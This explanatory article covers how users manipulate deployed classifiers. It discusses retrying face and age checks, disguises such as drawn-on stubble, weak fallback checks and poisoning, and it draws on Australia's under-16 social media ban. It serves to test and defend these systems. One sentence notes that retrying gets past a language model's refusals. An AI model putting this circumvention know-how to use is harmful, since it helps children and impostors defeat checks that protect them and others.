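# How users can manipulate a deployed classifier, and how the robustness and resilience of its features can be tested

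## What does a deployed classifier see, and which parts can a user reach?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as genuine or fraudulent, over or under eighteen, or likely or unlikely to repay a loan. Banks, card companies, benefit offices and websites with age limits run classifiers on live requests, and the result often determines within seconds whether a person gets an account or a payment, or is refused. Developers build the model from past cases with known answers, then test it on other cases from the same pool. Deployment, when the model starts to work on live requests, breaks an assumption behind that test because the people being classified now supply part of the input. They also see the result, many of them stand to gain or lose money from it, and they can often try again.

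Users can also change a classifier's input without committing a crime, as when an applicant rounds up her income or takes off her glasses because her first face check failed.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone asks for a loan of $2,000 in a bank's app. She types her income, address and date of birth, photographs her identity card and looks into the phone's camera. The app adds data she did not type, such as the phone's model and network address. A service at the bank then turns all of this into features, the individual values that the model takes as input. Her features include a declared monthly income of 3,000, a similarity of 0.91 between her face and the photo on the card, 1 application from this phone in the past 24 hours, and 0 missed payments on file at the credit bureau. Anything about her that is not captured in the features cannot affect the model's output.

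One of those features is the output of another model. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a one-to-one comparison as comparing a new sample from a person with a stored reference to produce a score. Classifiers are often chained in this way, so an error in an earlier model reaches the later one as an ordinary number.

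The loan model combines the features into its own score, say 0.83, where higher means more likely to repay. The bank has set the threshold for approval at 0.70. Almeida, describing such systems on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank, uses "decision layer" for the service that turns the model's output into a business decision. This layer may also apply plain rules, such as requiring a human to review every loan above a certain size. The app then shows the applicant the decision.

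The user therefore both supplies input to the classifier and sees its result. Almeida says trouble arises when users can control some of the features and somebody gains by changing the result. When the classifier answers immediately, with no human in between, the problem is worse because users can learn what works sooner.

### The threshold and the two kinds of error

A false acceptance occurs when the system passes someone it should refuse, and a false rejection occurs when it refuses someone it should pass. The invented figures below cover 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 should pass and 100 should be refused. The pattern is general because the scores of the two groups nearly always overlap.

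| Threshold | False acceptances (of 100) | False rejections (of 900) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| 0.70 | 8 | 45 | 53 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 180 | 181 |

A higher threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The last column, where 0.50 does best, treats both errors as equally costly. If one false acceptance costs the bank as much as ten false rejections, the total costs for the three rows are 209, 125 and 190 units, so the middle threshold is best. No threshold can remove both errors; only a better model or better features can.

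Rules for identity checks also reflect a judgement that one kind of error is worse than the other. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require face matching and other one-to-one biometric comparisons to have a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000, but allow a false non-match rate of up to 1 in 100, which is a hundred times higher.

Those two rates describe comparisons, which are only one part of a check. The international standard *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (ISO/IEC, 2021) uses false match and false non-match rates to measure comparisons, and false accept and false reject rates to measure the whole verification system. Failed captures and permitted retries affect the system's rates but not the comparison rates, so a vendor can quote an excellent match rate for a system that still lets too many people through.

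### Who controls each feature

Finding out which features a user can reach requires tracing each value back to its source. Almeida notes that this depends entirely on how the engineers built the system, and that the model's builders may have to ask software and data engineers where its inputs come from. The sources fall into four kinds.

Users can most easily change the values they state themselves, such as declared income or a typed date of birth. Almeida gives the example of a health insurer that offers a benefit to people with a high predicted risk of heart disease and doesn't verify their age. In the model he shows, predicted risk starts to climb steeply at around 54. Customers who discover this can raise their score by entering a different age.

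When a feature comes from a sensor, such as a camera capturing a live face or an identity card, the user controls only what the sensor records. An applicant can change the light, put on glasses or hold up a mask, but she cannot directly set the similarity score to 0.95. NIST uses the term presentation attack for showing something to a biometric sensor to interfere with the system. It also describes injection attacks, in which the attacker feeds a forged image or video straight into the software. Where this is possible, the attacker can choose a face image almost as freely as typed text.

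History features are values that a system computes from a user's past behaviour, such as the number of applications made from one phone in a day or the age of a phone account. NIST recommends both as fraud checks. It places the first under velocity, which is the frequency and pattern of transactions over a period, and the second under account tenure. Users don't enter these values directly, but they can change them by acting, waiting or using a different phone.

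Institutions hold the rest, such as the record of a driving licence at a state motor vehicle department or of missed payments at a credit bureau. An applicant cannot edit these records, but she decides which one the system looks up because she supplies the name and number. If she uses a stolen identity, every value from the institution is correct but belongs to somebody else. For this reason, the NIST guidelines separate validation, which confirms that the details are accurate, from verification, which links them to the person applying. Verification often relies on a camera image of the applicant's face, so the features that are hardest to alter depend on one that is easier to alter.

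Many features combine data the user declares with data from other sources. For example, a debt ratio might divide the monthly debt payments reported by a credit bureau by the monthly income a user declares. If the bureau reports payments of $900 and she declares an income of $3,000, the ratio is 30%. If she declares $4,500 instead, the ratio falls to 20%, even though the bureau's figure is the same. A user can reach a computed feature if she can reach any of its inputs. The manipulation cost, which is how hard it is for her to change the feature by a given amount, is a separate question.

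### Four routes to an error, and two names for them

Use can push a system into error by four routes:

- A user tries again with nothing changed and profits from chance differences between one capture and the next.
- She changes features.
- She learns from the answers which changes pay.
- Her behaviour alters stored data, either the system's record of her or the examples from which developers will train the next version of the model.

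In practice, users can combine these routes. NIST requires identity services to prevent rejected applicants from working out which of their details matched official sources. Otherwise, someone with stolen personal data could use the refusals to correct inconsistencies one by one until the record looked genuine.

Researchers classify attacks through these routes as evasion or poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, sorts them first by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens at deployment, when the attacker changes an input so that the finished model misclassifies it, without changing the model. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training examples, or tampers with the model directly, so that the model itself is faulty. Evasion doesn't affect the score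 of an honest stranger who applies the next day, but poisoning may change it.

The taxonomy also lists six capabilities that an attacker may have. An ordinary user nearly always has two of them, query access and some control over her own input. She sometimes has a little control over training data, but she normally can't reach the model's parameters or source code. Changing features is evasion in the strict sense, and learning from the classifier's answers is preparation for it. Altering one's own stored record also counts as evasion as long as the model stays fixed, even though the change passes through a database. The taxonomy has no entry for retrying with an unchanged input, which is a gap for anyone who uses it as a checklist for an identity or age check.

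Reported cases of evasion are mostly crude. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues reports that ID.me, which checked identities for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures and videos of others to claim unemployment benefits. The figure covers only attempts the company noticed, so it doesn't show how many succeeded. The taxonomy also reports an analysis of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation. Pages that fooled the detector outright would not be among those 4,600, so more skilful attacks may be missing.

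Poisoning is harder to carry out because it requires some influence over the training process, and the taxonomy has only a few documented cases. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family. Both systems updated continuously from incoming data. Almeida advises retraining often so that the model learns from past exploits. Frequent retraining does shorten the time a trick works, but it also gives users more regular opportunities to influence the training data. Which effect is larger probably depends on who assigns the labels.

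### Why an error that repeats is worse

Some errors are close to random. If a shaking hand blurs a frame, an impostor may score just above the threshold but would probably fail on the next try. The operator can budget for losses from such errors because they follow the measured rate. At a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, a million impostor attempts lead to about 100 false acceptances.

A systematic error recurs whenever the same kind of input appears. For example, a classifier might accept everyone who wears a certain style of patterned glasses. If 1 in 10,000 impostors in the test wore them, the test would report a false acceptance rate of 0.01% from this error, the same as for the random error above. If a description of the glasses then spread online and 5% of impostors started wearing them, false acceptances from this error would rise 500-fold without any change to the model. The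 test rate depended on how common the glasses were, which users can change.

Different systems can also share such an error. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks developed on one model that also succeed against another, and they cite findings that models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping boundaries between classes. Switching suppliers may therefore not fix the problem.

False rejections can also be systematic, so that the same people are rejected every time and gain little from trying again. NIST requires that a demographic group's error rate be at most 25% higher than that of the whole population, so an overall false non-match rate of 0.006 allows 0.0075 for any one group. The provider must meet this limit with one fixed threshold for everybody.

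### Robustness and resilience

Robustness and resilience are easy to confuse. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the agency is now revising, follows an ISO/IEC specification in defining robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". It defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event", and adds that a resilient system should "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary".

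A classifier is robust if its decisions stay correct when inputs change within stated limits, whether by accident or on purpose. Resilience is how well the service around the model keeps working through faults, missing data, sudden change or attack, and how fast it recovers. The definitions partly overlap, since NIST includes adversarial use in what resilience must cover.

A system can be robust without being resilient. Suppose an identity check has a face comparison whose error rates hardly change in dim light, with cheap cameras or against masks, but each request also needs a reply from a single licence database. One Saturday the database stops responding for forty minutes. Nobody specified what an empty field should contain, so the software fills in a zero, which the model treats as "no such licence", and it refuses every applicant. After the database recovers, many of the same people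 keep failing until Sunday because a history feature counts their failed checks over the past 24 hours. The face comparison worked throughout, but the service lacked a fallback, such as the feature flags that Almeida recommends, which are conditions in the code that engineers can switch without redeploying the service. With one, they could have sent applicants to manual review within minutes.

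## What happens when a user fails a check and may try again?

Retrying would not have helped the applicants who failed on that Saturday, because an empty database field gave the same result each time. Most checks are less consistent. If the light changes between photographs or the person tilts her head, a score just below the threshold may rise just above it.

Biometric testers count both attempts and transactions. An attempt is one try at a check, and a transaction is the whole series of tries that leads to one decision. Someone who fails a face scan twice and passes on the third try has made three attempts in one transaction, and the operator lets her in despite the two failures.

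### How small chances add up

Suppose a website must keep out people under 16 and relies on facial age estimation, in which a model estimates a person's age from a photograph. On any one attempt the model wrongly passes a fifteen-year-old with probability p, which is 5%. She therefore fails one attempt with probability 1 − p, or 0.95. If attempts are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next, she fails n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case she passes at least once, and her chance of getting in is

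1 − (1 − p)^n

If a classifier has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a user on each independent attempt, the chance that the user passes at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. With 24 attempts it is 71%, although the error rate per attempt is still 5%. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting past a language model's safeguards, because the model may refuse a harmful request once and answer it on a later try.

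The calculation depends on the rule that a user who passes once is accepted, regardless of earlier failures. Operators rarely state this rule explicitly.

### People who pass easily and people who never do

So far we have assumed that every fifteen-year-old has the same chance of passing. But some look nineteen and some look twelve, and the 5% is an average over all of them. At the extreme, 5% of fifteen-year-olds might pass every time and the other 95% never. Testing each person once would still give an error rate of 5%, but 5% would get in whether the site allowed one attempt or 24.

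Real populations probably lie in between. A common way to describe them is the Beta distribution, which spreads a probability over people according to two parameters, a and b, with a mean of a/(a + b). Beta(0.1, 1.9) has a mean of 0.1/2, which is again 5%, but a very uneven spread. About 69% of people have less than a 1% chance per attempt, while about 2% pass more often than they fail. For any one person the chance of n failures in a row is still (1 − p)^n. Averaged over the whole distribution, it becomes a product of n factors:

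(1.9/2) × (2.9/3) × (3.9/4) × …

Five factors multiply to 0.863, so 14% of people get in within five attempts. Twenty-four factors multiply to 0.752, so 25% do.

| Attempts allowed | Everybody has a 5% chance | Chances differ, average 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 24 | 71% | 25% |

The right-hand column grows more slowly because people who pass easily do so early and stop trying, so those who remain are increasingly people who hardly ever pass. Among people who failed the first attempt, 3.3% succeed on the second. On the 24th attempt, 0.4% of those still trying succeed.

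Both columns start at 5%, so an operator cannot determine from first attempts alone which column describes the real users. A tester who saw 25% of people get in within 24 attempts, and who assumed the attempts were independent, would calculate an error rate of 1.2% per attempt, about a quarter of the true first-attempt rate.

The left-hand column is a worst case only if each person's chance of passing stays the same on every try. Users who learn something from each refusal, or who change their appearance between scans, may do better on the tenth try than on the first, and then the real figure can exceed the formula's. It is safer to measure whole transactions by letting test subjects retry as often as real users could and counting how many get in.

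Retries mostly help people whose estimates average just below the threshold. In an invented example, the threshold is 16 and the model's estimates for each face vary from scan to scan with a standard deviation of half a year. A fifteen-year-old whose estimates average 15.5 passes on about 16% of scans, and five attempts raise her chance of passing at least once to 58%. A child whose estimates average 14 would have less than one chance in a thousand even after 24 attempts.

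### Attempt rates and transaction rates

The ISO/IEC standard for biometric testing separates the error rates of comparisons from those of whole systems, and links the two using the failure-to-acquire rate, which is the share of attempts in which the system gets no usable sample. If 2% of attempts fail this way, and the system wrongly rejects 3% of honest users' usable samples, then the false rejection rate for a single attempt is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.9%. For impostors, failed captures slightly reduce the false acceptance rate because an attempt without a sample can't match anything.

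These formulas apply to transactions with only one attempt. Allowing more attempts raises the rate of false acceptances per transaction and lowers the rate of false rejections. A vendor can therefore make a product look better on both measures by quoting false acceptances per attempt and false rejections per transaction. Buyers should ask for both rates per transaction, at the retry limit they plan to use.

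Whether an error rate is measured per attempt or across all of a user's attempts matters less when the rate is tiny. At NIST's limit of 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons, five independent attempts give an impostor about a 5 in 10,000 chance of passing, which many services could accept. Age estimation has much higher error rates for people near the age threshold, so allowing retries there can determine whether the check works at all.

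### Retries under Australia's ban for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update on ten platforms from the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists among its concerns that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until it returned a result of 16 or over.

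Providers of age-check technology generally recommend no more than five attempts. eSafety found that some platforms allowed ten or more. Some also let users repeat the same type of check every time somebody flagged the account as a child's, even where that check gave only low confidence that the user was 16 or over.

eSafety illustrates the second fault with a fifteen-year-old it calls Jo. Jo had truthfully told a platform the age of 14. When the ban began, the platform offered an age check, and a face scan put Jo at 16 or over. Some weeks later Jo's father reported the account. The platform agreed that there was reason for suspicion and asked for another check, and Jo chose the face scan again because it had worked the first time. It worked the second time as well.

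The repeat check was a weak test because a second scan mostly repeats the error of the first. In the uneven population described earlier, a random member has a 5% chance of passing one scan. Someone who has already passed one has a 37% chance of passing the next, because passing is a sign that the model overestimates their face. If the platform allows five tries at the repeat check, their chance of passing it rises to 75%.

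Two other practices in the update gave children extra attempts. At least one platform wrote to users who had already declared an age under 16 and invited them to take an age check in case they had entered it wrongly. The platform said it wanted to avoid shutting out people who were old enough, but eSafety considered it obvious that many children would take the check in the hope of passing, and facial age estimation is least reliable for ages close to 16. Elsewhere, a person who entered an under-16 birth date was blocked for only hours and could return the next day with an earlier birth date.

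Commissioner Julie Inman Grant told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that one app used an outside service that let children redo their age scan 24 times a day, according to Rintoul's *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban*. She said she could not name the app for legal reasons. The limit resets each day, so it doesn't cap a child's total attempts, which could reach 168 in a week. By then, 38% of the uneven population would have passed, compared with nearly everyone if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success.

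It is unclear how many children kept accounts this way. eSafety says it is "likely" many did, but gives no count, and it cautions that the practices it describes do not yet prove that any platform broke the law. In its survey of 898 parents and carers, 66.8% of those whose child still had an account said the platform hadn't yet asked the child to verify their age. A bigger eSafety study, which follows more than 4,000 children, had similar results. According to Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids*, just over half of children said their account stayed active because nobody had asked them to prove their age, and 18.2% said a check had wrongly confirmed them as 16 or over. That 18.2% includes children who passed on the first try as well as those who passed after several. In those first months, missing checks seem to have mattered more than repeatable ones, though repeatable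 checks would matter more if platforms started to check everyone.

Opinions differ on why platforms set such generous retry limits. Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules says eSafety* quotes a commentator, Nicholls, who argues that the gaps "are not accidental" and reflect rational commercial behaviour, since the law leaves platforms a lot of discretion. Platforms do have a commercial reason to keep users, but a designer worried mainly about adults with bad cameras would also choose a generous limit, so we can't infer the motive from the limit alone. It is harder to explain by concern for adults why a platform would allow the same scan after a credible report that the user is a child.

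### Enforcement up to December 2026

No Australian rule sets the number of attempts, but the technology's providers recommend a maximum of five. eSafety's guidance doesn't set a required accuracy either, according to the Australian Computer Society's *Social media firms not required to check all Australians ages*. A platform breaks the law if it fails to take reasonable steps overall, and in a court case the judges would decide what was reasonable. An operator could therefore allow more than five attempts without automatically breaking the law.

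In March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on action in at least some of these cases by mid-year. Courts could then impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Rintoul reported that no platform had received a penalty under the ban by late May. On 27 June the government announced that it would double the maximum penalty (The Straits Times, *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms*, 2026). In August a Senate committee supported higher penalties and stronger powers for the commissioner (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026).

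By October the maximum stood at A$109.2 million, and the commissioner could demand internal documents and question current and former employees, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. The communications minister told Bloomberg that the commissioner was using the new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over the five services. Nobody had filed the case by 20 October, according to Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026). Reddit was challenging the ban before Australia's highest court, which heard argument in November.

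On 6 December Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported that it had removed 1,536,000 accounts of under-16s since Australia's social media ban began, up from about 750,000 announced in August. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) adds that the company had stepped up efforts to stop teenagers from registering again. The total counts accounts, so a child who opens a new account after losing one, and then loses that too, can be counted twice.

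### How many attempts are safe?

The NIST guidelines set numerical limits on failed attempts, though for returning users who log in and not for age checks. They allow at most 100 consecutive failures on one account with a given authenticator, such as a password or a code generator. For biometrics, the first limit is five consecutive failures, or ten if the system also detects presentation attacks. After that, the system must delay each further attempt by at least 30 seconds.

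A limit of 100 tries is reasonable for a secret that is hard to guess, though age-check providers recommend only five for their checks. Someone guessing a random six-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it within 100 tries. The other password rules rely on this limit. For instance, services must reject common passwords, but NIST sees little benefit in an extremely long list of banned ones, because the limit already stops an online attacker who works through likely guesses.

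The same reasoning gives a cap on attempts for any check. To keep false acceptances below about 1% of transactions, the number of attempts times the false acceptance rate per attempt (n × p) must stay below about 1%. A face comparison with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore allows about 100 attempts. An age estimate that wrongly passes 5% of fifteen-year-olds exceeds the limit on the first attempt. Allowing five attempts instead of 24 would reduce false acceptances, but no cap can make such a check strong for people close to the threshold.

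An operator that caps attempts must also decide how to count them. NIST counts consecutive failures on each account, so a success resets the count, and someone guessing another person's password may get a new allowance whenever the owner logs in. Counting per account works when the account already exists, but a user whose age is checked at sign-up doesn't have one yet and can start again with another email address after reaching the limit. In the larger eSafety study, 8.5% of children said they had opened a new account after losing the old one. The operator could count by device or by face instead, but would have to keep data that identifies people who never became customers. This is hard to reconcile with privacy law, and eSafety's *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry* encourages platforms to collect as little data as they can.

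### Moving to a different check

When a user reaches the cap, or when somebody reports her account, the operator can switch her to another method. eSafety calls this a layered or "waterfall" approach. If the platform still has reason to suspect a user who has passed one kind of age check, she should take a second, more robust one, such as a check against a bank record or an identity document. *Social media minimum age restrictions*, by three lawyers at the Australian firm Clayton Utz (Gascoyne, Sivell and Grassi, 2026), reads the compliance update the same way. It says that repeated attempts with one method conflict with the guidance, because the guidance calls for escalation while signs remain that the user is under 16.

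Escalation works because different methods make different mistakes. A fifteen-year-old who looks nineteen will fool one face scan after another, but her looks don't affect the date of birth her bank holds. If the second method wrongly passes 5% of under-16s, and its errors don't depend on how old a person looks, Jo's chance of passing the repeat check falls from 37% to 5%.

The benefit disappears if the second method is weaker than the first. Suppose a bank's face comparison lets through 0.05% of impostors over a full transaction. Customers who fail it can phone a help desk and answer personal questions instead, and 10% of well-prepared impostors answer these correctly. Such an impostor can cover the camera lens, fail at once and still succeed by phone about 10% of the time. A face comparison that let through a tenth as many impostors would lower his chances by less than 0.05 percentage points.

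Operators can easily overlook the risk in the fallback because the bank sees little fraud there at first. Until someone exploits it, most of the people who reach it are honest customers with broken cameras. To find the risk, testers have to send impostors who fail the first check on purpose.

The eSafety update describes something close to a weak fallback. Some platforms accepted the word of anyone who claimed to be a parent and said a child was 16 or over, yet demanded stronger proof, such as a lawyer's letter, from a parent who reported that a child was under age. In the larger study, 10.9% of children said their parents had helped them get round the restrictions. Other platforms responded to a report by having a moderator review the account's activity. If the moderator found no evidence of a child, the platform left the account open without asking for an age check, so a child who posted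 little could go undetected.

Australian law also restricts escalation. Platforms may offer a check of government identity documents, but they may not require it and must always provide a reasonable alternative. The rule protects people who have no such document or don't want to give it to a social media company. But the alternative has to be about as hard to fool as the document check, or under-age users will choose the alternative.

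### What a cap costs honest users

eSafety accepts that users need some retries after a real technical mishap. An old phone camera may produce a blurred image, and some people have scars, facial paralysis or other features that were rare among the faces the model learned from. For them a low cap can mean exclusion.

The table below adds honest users aged 16 or over to the uneven population of under-16s. The model wrongly refuses these older users on 10% of attempts on average, but the rate also varies from person to person, following a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution. All the figures are invented.

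| Attempts allowed | Under-16s who get in (of 1,000) | Older users locked out (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 105 | 39 |
| 5 | 137 | 24 |
| 10 | 185 | 13 |
| 24 | 248 | 6 |

The first two retries let in 61 older users who had been wrongly rejected, along with 55 more children. Raising the cap from five attempts to 24 lets in only 18 more older users and another 111 children. The best cap depends on how many older users and children arrive and on how serious each error is. If nine older users arrived for every child, raising the cap from five to 24 would let in about 166 more older users for every 111 additional children, and an operator who considered the two errors equally serious would choose 24.

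An operator who assumed that attempts were independent would overestimate the harm from retries and underestimate the harm from caps. If every older user had the same 10% chance of refusal on each attempt, only 1 in 100,000 would fail five times in a row, and a cap of five attempts would seem harmless. In the table, that cap locks out 24 in 1,000.

Extra tries with the same method are also a poor remedy for the people who are wrongly refused most often. A woman whose camera or face causes a refusal nine times in ten has a 59% chance of being locked out after five attempts and an 8% chance after 24. A different method might let her in at once. The harm a cap does therefore depends mostly on what the operator offers next, and a strong alternative makes a low cap much easier to justify. eSafety received some complaints about platforms shutting out people who were 16 or over, but didn't find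 the problem to be widespread. This finding is only mildly reassuring about caps, because it comes from a period when many platforms allowed plenty of retries or didn't check at all.

Operators can also reduce the conflict by leaving attempts that produced no usable image out of the failure count, since those attempts gave the user no chance of being falsely accepted. This works only if the user can't cancel a scan after seeing that it is going badly.

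Another option is to average the estimates from all of a user's scans, rather than letting her in after any single pass. Extra attempts then reduce the noise instead of giving her more chances. The fifteen-year-old whose estimates averaged 15.5 had a 58% chance of getting in when one pass out of five was enough, but would have about a 1% chance if the site averaged her five scans. An older user whose estimates averaged 16.5 would still get in about 99% of the time. Averaging can't correct a consistent error, though. If the model puts a fifteen-year-old's face at 17 on average, averaging five scans makes her more likely to get in than a single scan would.

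## What happens when users change the features a classifier reads?

Users can also create a consistent error on purpose. If a model treats stubble as a sign of adulthood, a child who draws stubble on his chin with an eyebrow pencil may pass as an adult on the first attempt.

### Drawn-on stubble and lipstick

*Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured how often such changes work. The researchers took photographs of children from three public collections and used software to draw beard stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick on each face. The drawings were deliberately crude, about what a child could manage with a marker or a parent's cosmetics. Seven openly available models estimated each child's age with and without the drawing. An estimate of 13 or over counted as a pass, since 13 is a common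 minimum age on social media.

The main measure is the flip rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies after a stated change. Here it is the share of correctly refused children whom the model passes once they have the drawing on their face. One of the models, MiVOLO, correctly refused about 80 of every 100 children in the UTKFace collection. With stubble, it passed 49 of those 80, a flip rate of 61%. It had wrongly passed the other 20 from the start, so in total it passed about 69 of every 100 children.

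Averaged over all models and collections, the flip rate was 20.8% for stubble, 9.9% for lipstick, 4.8% for eye makeup and 2.5% for a moustache. The rates varied widely around these averages. Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest rate among the three collections.

| Model | Average error on unaltered faces (years) | Flip rate, stubble | Flip rate, lipstick |
|---|---|---|---|
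| LLaVA-1.6 | 3.2 | 0.2–7.3% | 0.1–3.4% |
| ViT-Age | 3.3 | 10.1–37.3% | 0.8–6.5% |
| FairFace | 3.4 | 7.6–30.3% | 3.9–6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.4 | 7.4–16.5% | 7.1–10.7% |
| MiVOLO | 5.1 | 42.5–61.4% | 7.5–13.2% |
| SigLIP2 | 7.3 | 11.3–21.0% | 17.8–39.5% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 9.0 | 14.4–23.6% | 9.7–17.7% |

LLaVA-1.6 and ViT-Age had similar errors on unaltered faces, but stubble flipped up to 37% of ViT-Age's correct refusals and at most 7% of LLaVA-1.6's. A buyer who compared only the errors on unaltered faces would miss this difference. Results with one drawing also do not predict results with another. Lipstick fooled SigLIP2 more often than stubble did, while stubble fooled MiVOLO far more often than lipstick did.

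Changes in overall accuracy can also hide the effect of a manipulation. On average, the models correctly refused 87.9% of the children both with and without a moustache. The moustache let 2.5% of the correctly refused children pass, but the total stayed the same because about as many children who had passed without it were refused with it. These changes wouldn't cancel out among real users, because a boy whose moustache lowers his estimated age can wash it off.

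Sarridis and colleagues attribute the weakness to the training photographs. Facial hair is good evidence of adulthood in ordinary pictures, so a model that relies on it makes fewer errors in training. But this evidence is no longer reliable when children have a reason to fake facial hair.

The risk also differed between groups of children. In the FairFace collection, where the children were aged 3 to 9, stubble flipped 24.0% of correct refusals for Indian children and 23.7% for Black children, but 13.9% for East Asian children. Girls had higher flip rates than boys for all four drawings. The largest relative gap was for eye makeup, with a flip rate of 4.8% for girls and 2.4% for boys. For stubble, the rates were 19.2% for girls and 17.9% for boys, a difference that may be due to chance, since the group figures have no margins of error.

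More realistic changes mostly flipped more predictions. When an image generator added the same features, the flip rate rose to 36.3% for beards and 15.7% for moustaches, though it fell slightly for lipstick. This suggests that the crude drawings understate how well a good disguise could work. But the generator repaints part of the face, so it may also have altered the skin or jaw in ways that a pencil can't.

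### Can training repair the weakness?

Sarridis and colleagues then tried to repair the models. They left each model's internal description of a face unchanged and trained a small new classifier on top, using photographs that included some with the same four drawings. Of the five training methods they compared, BPA worked best. It sorts the photographs into clusters and reweights them so that unusual faces count for more. When only 1% of the children's photographs had drawings, BPA reduced MiVOLO's flip rate for stubble from 61% to 3.7%. Ordinary training on the same photographs reduced it to about 34%, which is a fairer baseline than 61% because both new classifiers had seen some drawings.

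This result has two limitations. The test used the same four drawings as the training, so an operator can't infer from it what would happen with a fake scar or a pair of reading glasses. Everyone in the test was also a child, so a classifier that refused every face would have scored perfectly, and an operator can't tell from the figures whether the repair made the models refuse more people who were old enough.

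The researchers made all the changes digitally, so no one wore a drawn-on beard in front of a camera. They used openly available models rather than the products that platforms buy, and tested them without other signals such as account activity and without a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. A liveness check wouldn't necessarily help, though, because a child with drawn-on stubble is a live person. The flip rates therefore measure how easily one component can be fooled, but not what share of children would get into a real service.

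### How common are disguises?

The best-known case of a child using a drawn-on moustache to fool an age check comes from a single family. Internet Matters, a British non-profit for child safety online, surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. One mother said she caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil, and that a platform's face scan then put his age at 15 (Euronews, 2026). The story shows that the trick can work, but we don't know how many boys tried it and failed.

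About a third of the children in that survey had got past age checks, according to Fortune's *gen alpha using makeup to pass age verification tech online* (2026). That figure covers every method. The most common was giving a false date of birth, which 13% of children had done, as the age-check industry group AVPA points out in its *Response to Internet Matters report*.

A larger survey for the British government puts a number on disguises. For BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 answered questions in May 2026. Of all the children, 39% said they had got past at least one age check, and 24% said they had done so by posing as someone old enough. Within that 24%, the methods were:

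- a false date of birth (45%)
- a parent's or relative's identity details (11%)
- altered images or a disguise (6%)
- somebody else's identity details (5%)

About 11% of all children had got past a check with a false date of birth, and about 1.4% with an altered image or a disguise. The second figure is based on roughly 35 children. It leaves out disguises that failed, because the question covered only checks that children had got past. Some children also may not have wanted to admit to anything on a device their parents had just handed them.

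Disguises may be rare partly because few children have needed one. Only 26% of the children had been asked for a face scan, while 56% had been asked for a date of birth. If every disguise was meant for a face scan, about one in 18 of the children asked for a scan had fooled one with a disguise. Disguises could become more common as more sites replace the date-of-birth box with a camera, and a trick that works can spread quickly. Half of the children who had got past a check said they had learned how from friends their own age.

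In interviews reported in *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), young people describe experimenting with makeup, costumes, lighting, and fake beards that wouldn't have fooled a person. They also describe a simpler method, having someone else do the scan. One 16-year-old boy said he had done a Snapchat face scan for his little sister. Training the model to ignore stubble wouldn't prevent this, because the model may well have estimated his age correctly, and the check failed because it didn't establish whose face was in front of the camera.

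### When is a change worth making?

The surveys fit the idea that children pick the easiest change that works. Entering a false date of birth takes a few taps, while a disguise takes materials, practice and some nerve. Strategic classification, a field named after a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues, models this idea mathematically.

Suppose a person's true features are x and she could present x′ instead. The classifier's decision f is 1 if it passes her and 0 if it refuses her. Moving from x to x′ has a manipulation cost c(x, x′), which includes money, time, effort and risk. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) writes her utility as

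[f(x′) − f(x)] − λ c(x, x′)

where λ is a positive number that sets how heavily the cost weighs against a better decision. The first part is what she gains from the change, and the second is what she pays for it. Her best response is the x′ that makes the whole expression as large as possible. If she already passes, she has nothing to gain and stays where she is. If she is refused, she looks for the cheapest x′ that passes and moves there, provided that λ times its cost is below 1. When the classifier reads many features, this means finding the cheapest combination of changes that alters the decision.

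For an example with one feature, suppose a bank lends to anyone who declares a monthly income of at least $4,000. The loan is worth $200 to each applicant, and each $100 of exaggeration costs her $20 in effort and risk. She will therefore exaggerate by up to $1,000:

| True income | Exaggeration needed | Cost | What she declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,900 | $1,100 | $220 | $2,900 |
| $3,400 | $600 | $120 | $4,000 |
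| $4,500 | none | none | $4,500 |

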